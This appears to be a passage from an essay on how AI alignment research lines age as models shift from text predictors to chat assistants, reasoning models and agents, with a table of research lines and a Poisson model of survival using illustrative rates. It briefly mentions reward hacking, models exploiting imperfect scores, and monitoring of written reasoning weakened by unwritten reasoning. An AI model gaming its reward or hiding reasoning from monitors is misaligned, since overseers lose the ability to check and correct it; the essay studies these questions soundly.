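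In his later comment, Herd wasn't sure that agents had changed the alignment landscape at all, and he wished more people were thinking about problems specific to agents. The incidents of 2026 have since made his original title look right. Someone who had switched to agent safety on his advice would have waited about two years for suitable models, which is a long time but not a bad outcome for a researcher. One partly successful forecast is weak evidence of how well researchers predict such changes in general, especially since people tend to remember the successes.

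### Checking a line's assumptions

These disputes are partly about how general research should be, but generality may matter less than whether a line's assumptions hold. On this account, which could be called the assumption account, a line survives a change if the new model still meets the assumptions the work relies on. It gives the right answer in several cases and the wrong one in at least one:

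| Line of research | What it assumes | Do newer models meet it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning a predictor | The model only predicts text | No, once chat assistants arrived | Stranded |
| Reading chains of thought | The model needs to write its reasoning down | Reasoning models did, GPT-6 Astra less so | Revived, then weakened |
| Reward hacking as a problem | The model learns from a score that its actions can influence | Yes, agents do | Revived |
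| Impact penalties | Designers can describe everything the agent might change | No, not on the internet | No public revival |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations are built from meaningful features | About as well as before | Google DeepMind gave them lower priority |

The account doesn't explain the decline of sparse autoencoders well. As far as anyone knows, newer models meet the method's main assumption about as well as older ones did, so the work should have kept its value. Instead it lost out to simple probes. The assumption may never have been true, but in that case a change of model didn't cause the decline.

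Whether a line of research gets used depends on the cost of competing methods as well as on the model. Chat assistants met the assumptions of Korbak's work on pretraining with human preferences, but most companies chose a cheaper method.

A more serious weakness is that people can decide what a piece of research assumed after seeing whether it lasted. The simulator theory seemed to require a pure predictor, so chat assistants should have stranded it. When it turned out to describe them quite well, its supporters could say that it had only required a model that learned its characters in pretraining. Used this way, the account can explain almost anything. It could be tested properly only if researchers stated their assumptions when they published, in a form that someone could check on the next model. Herd's remark that agents "think in English" comes close to this, so it is possible to say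 how far it was wrong.

The account helps explain why the general part of a finding often outlasts the precise part. The warning that a model will exploit an imperfect score assumes much less than Gao's curves for over-optimisation, which assume a learned reward model. The warning is also much less informative, because it doesn't predict when the exploitation will start.

### An illustration with made-up rates

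A simple model shows how quickly research might go out of date. Its numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose changes of model arrive at random, one every $\tau$ months on average, and a share $s$ of research lines survives each one. The number of changes in $T$ months then follows a Poisson distribution with mean $T/\tau$, and a line survives $n$ changes with probability $s^n$. Averaging over $n$ gives the probability that the line still applies:

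$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} e^{-T/\tau}\,\frac{(T/\tau)^n}{n!}\,s^n = e^{-(1-s)T/\tau}$$

ChatGPT and the o1 preview came out about 22 months apart. With $\tau = 22$, $s = 0.5$ and $T = 24$, a two-year project would have about a 58% chance of still applying when it finished.

Neither rate is known well enough to rely on that figure. There were three changes in the 79 months from May 2020 to December 2026. If changes arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap between them runs from 9 months to more than ten years. That uncertainty alone could put the figure anywhere from 0.26 to 0.91. The count is also debatable, because no single release marks the start of agents, and GPT-6 Astra's unwritten reasoning could reasonably count as a fourth change.

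The evidence on $s$ is no better. If two of the four lines of research on base models count as survivors, the true share could still be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Even that range is too narrow, because the same change affected all four at once and they aren't a random sample.

The formula also gives every line of research the same chance of surviving a change. If half of all lines instead survived a change 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average would still be 50%, but 40% of the lines would still apply after 66 months, compared with 22% if all were alike. More than nine in ten of those left would be lines with the 90% chance, so research that has already survived a change or two would be more likely to survive another than its age suggests.

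Finally, the formula treats stranding as permanent, but Lanham's 2022 proposal to monitor written reasoning was more useful after three years than after one.
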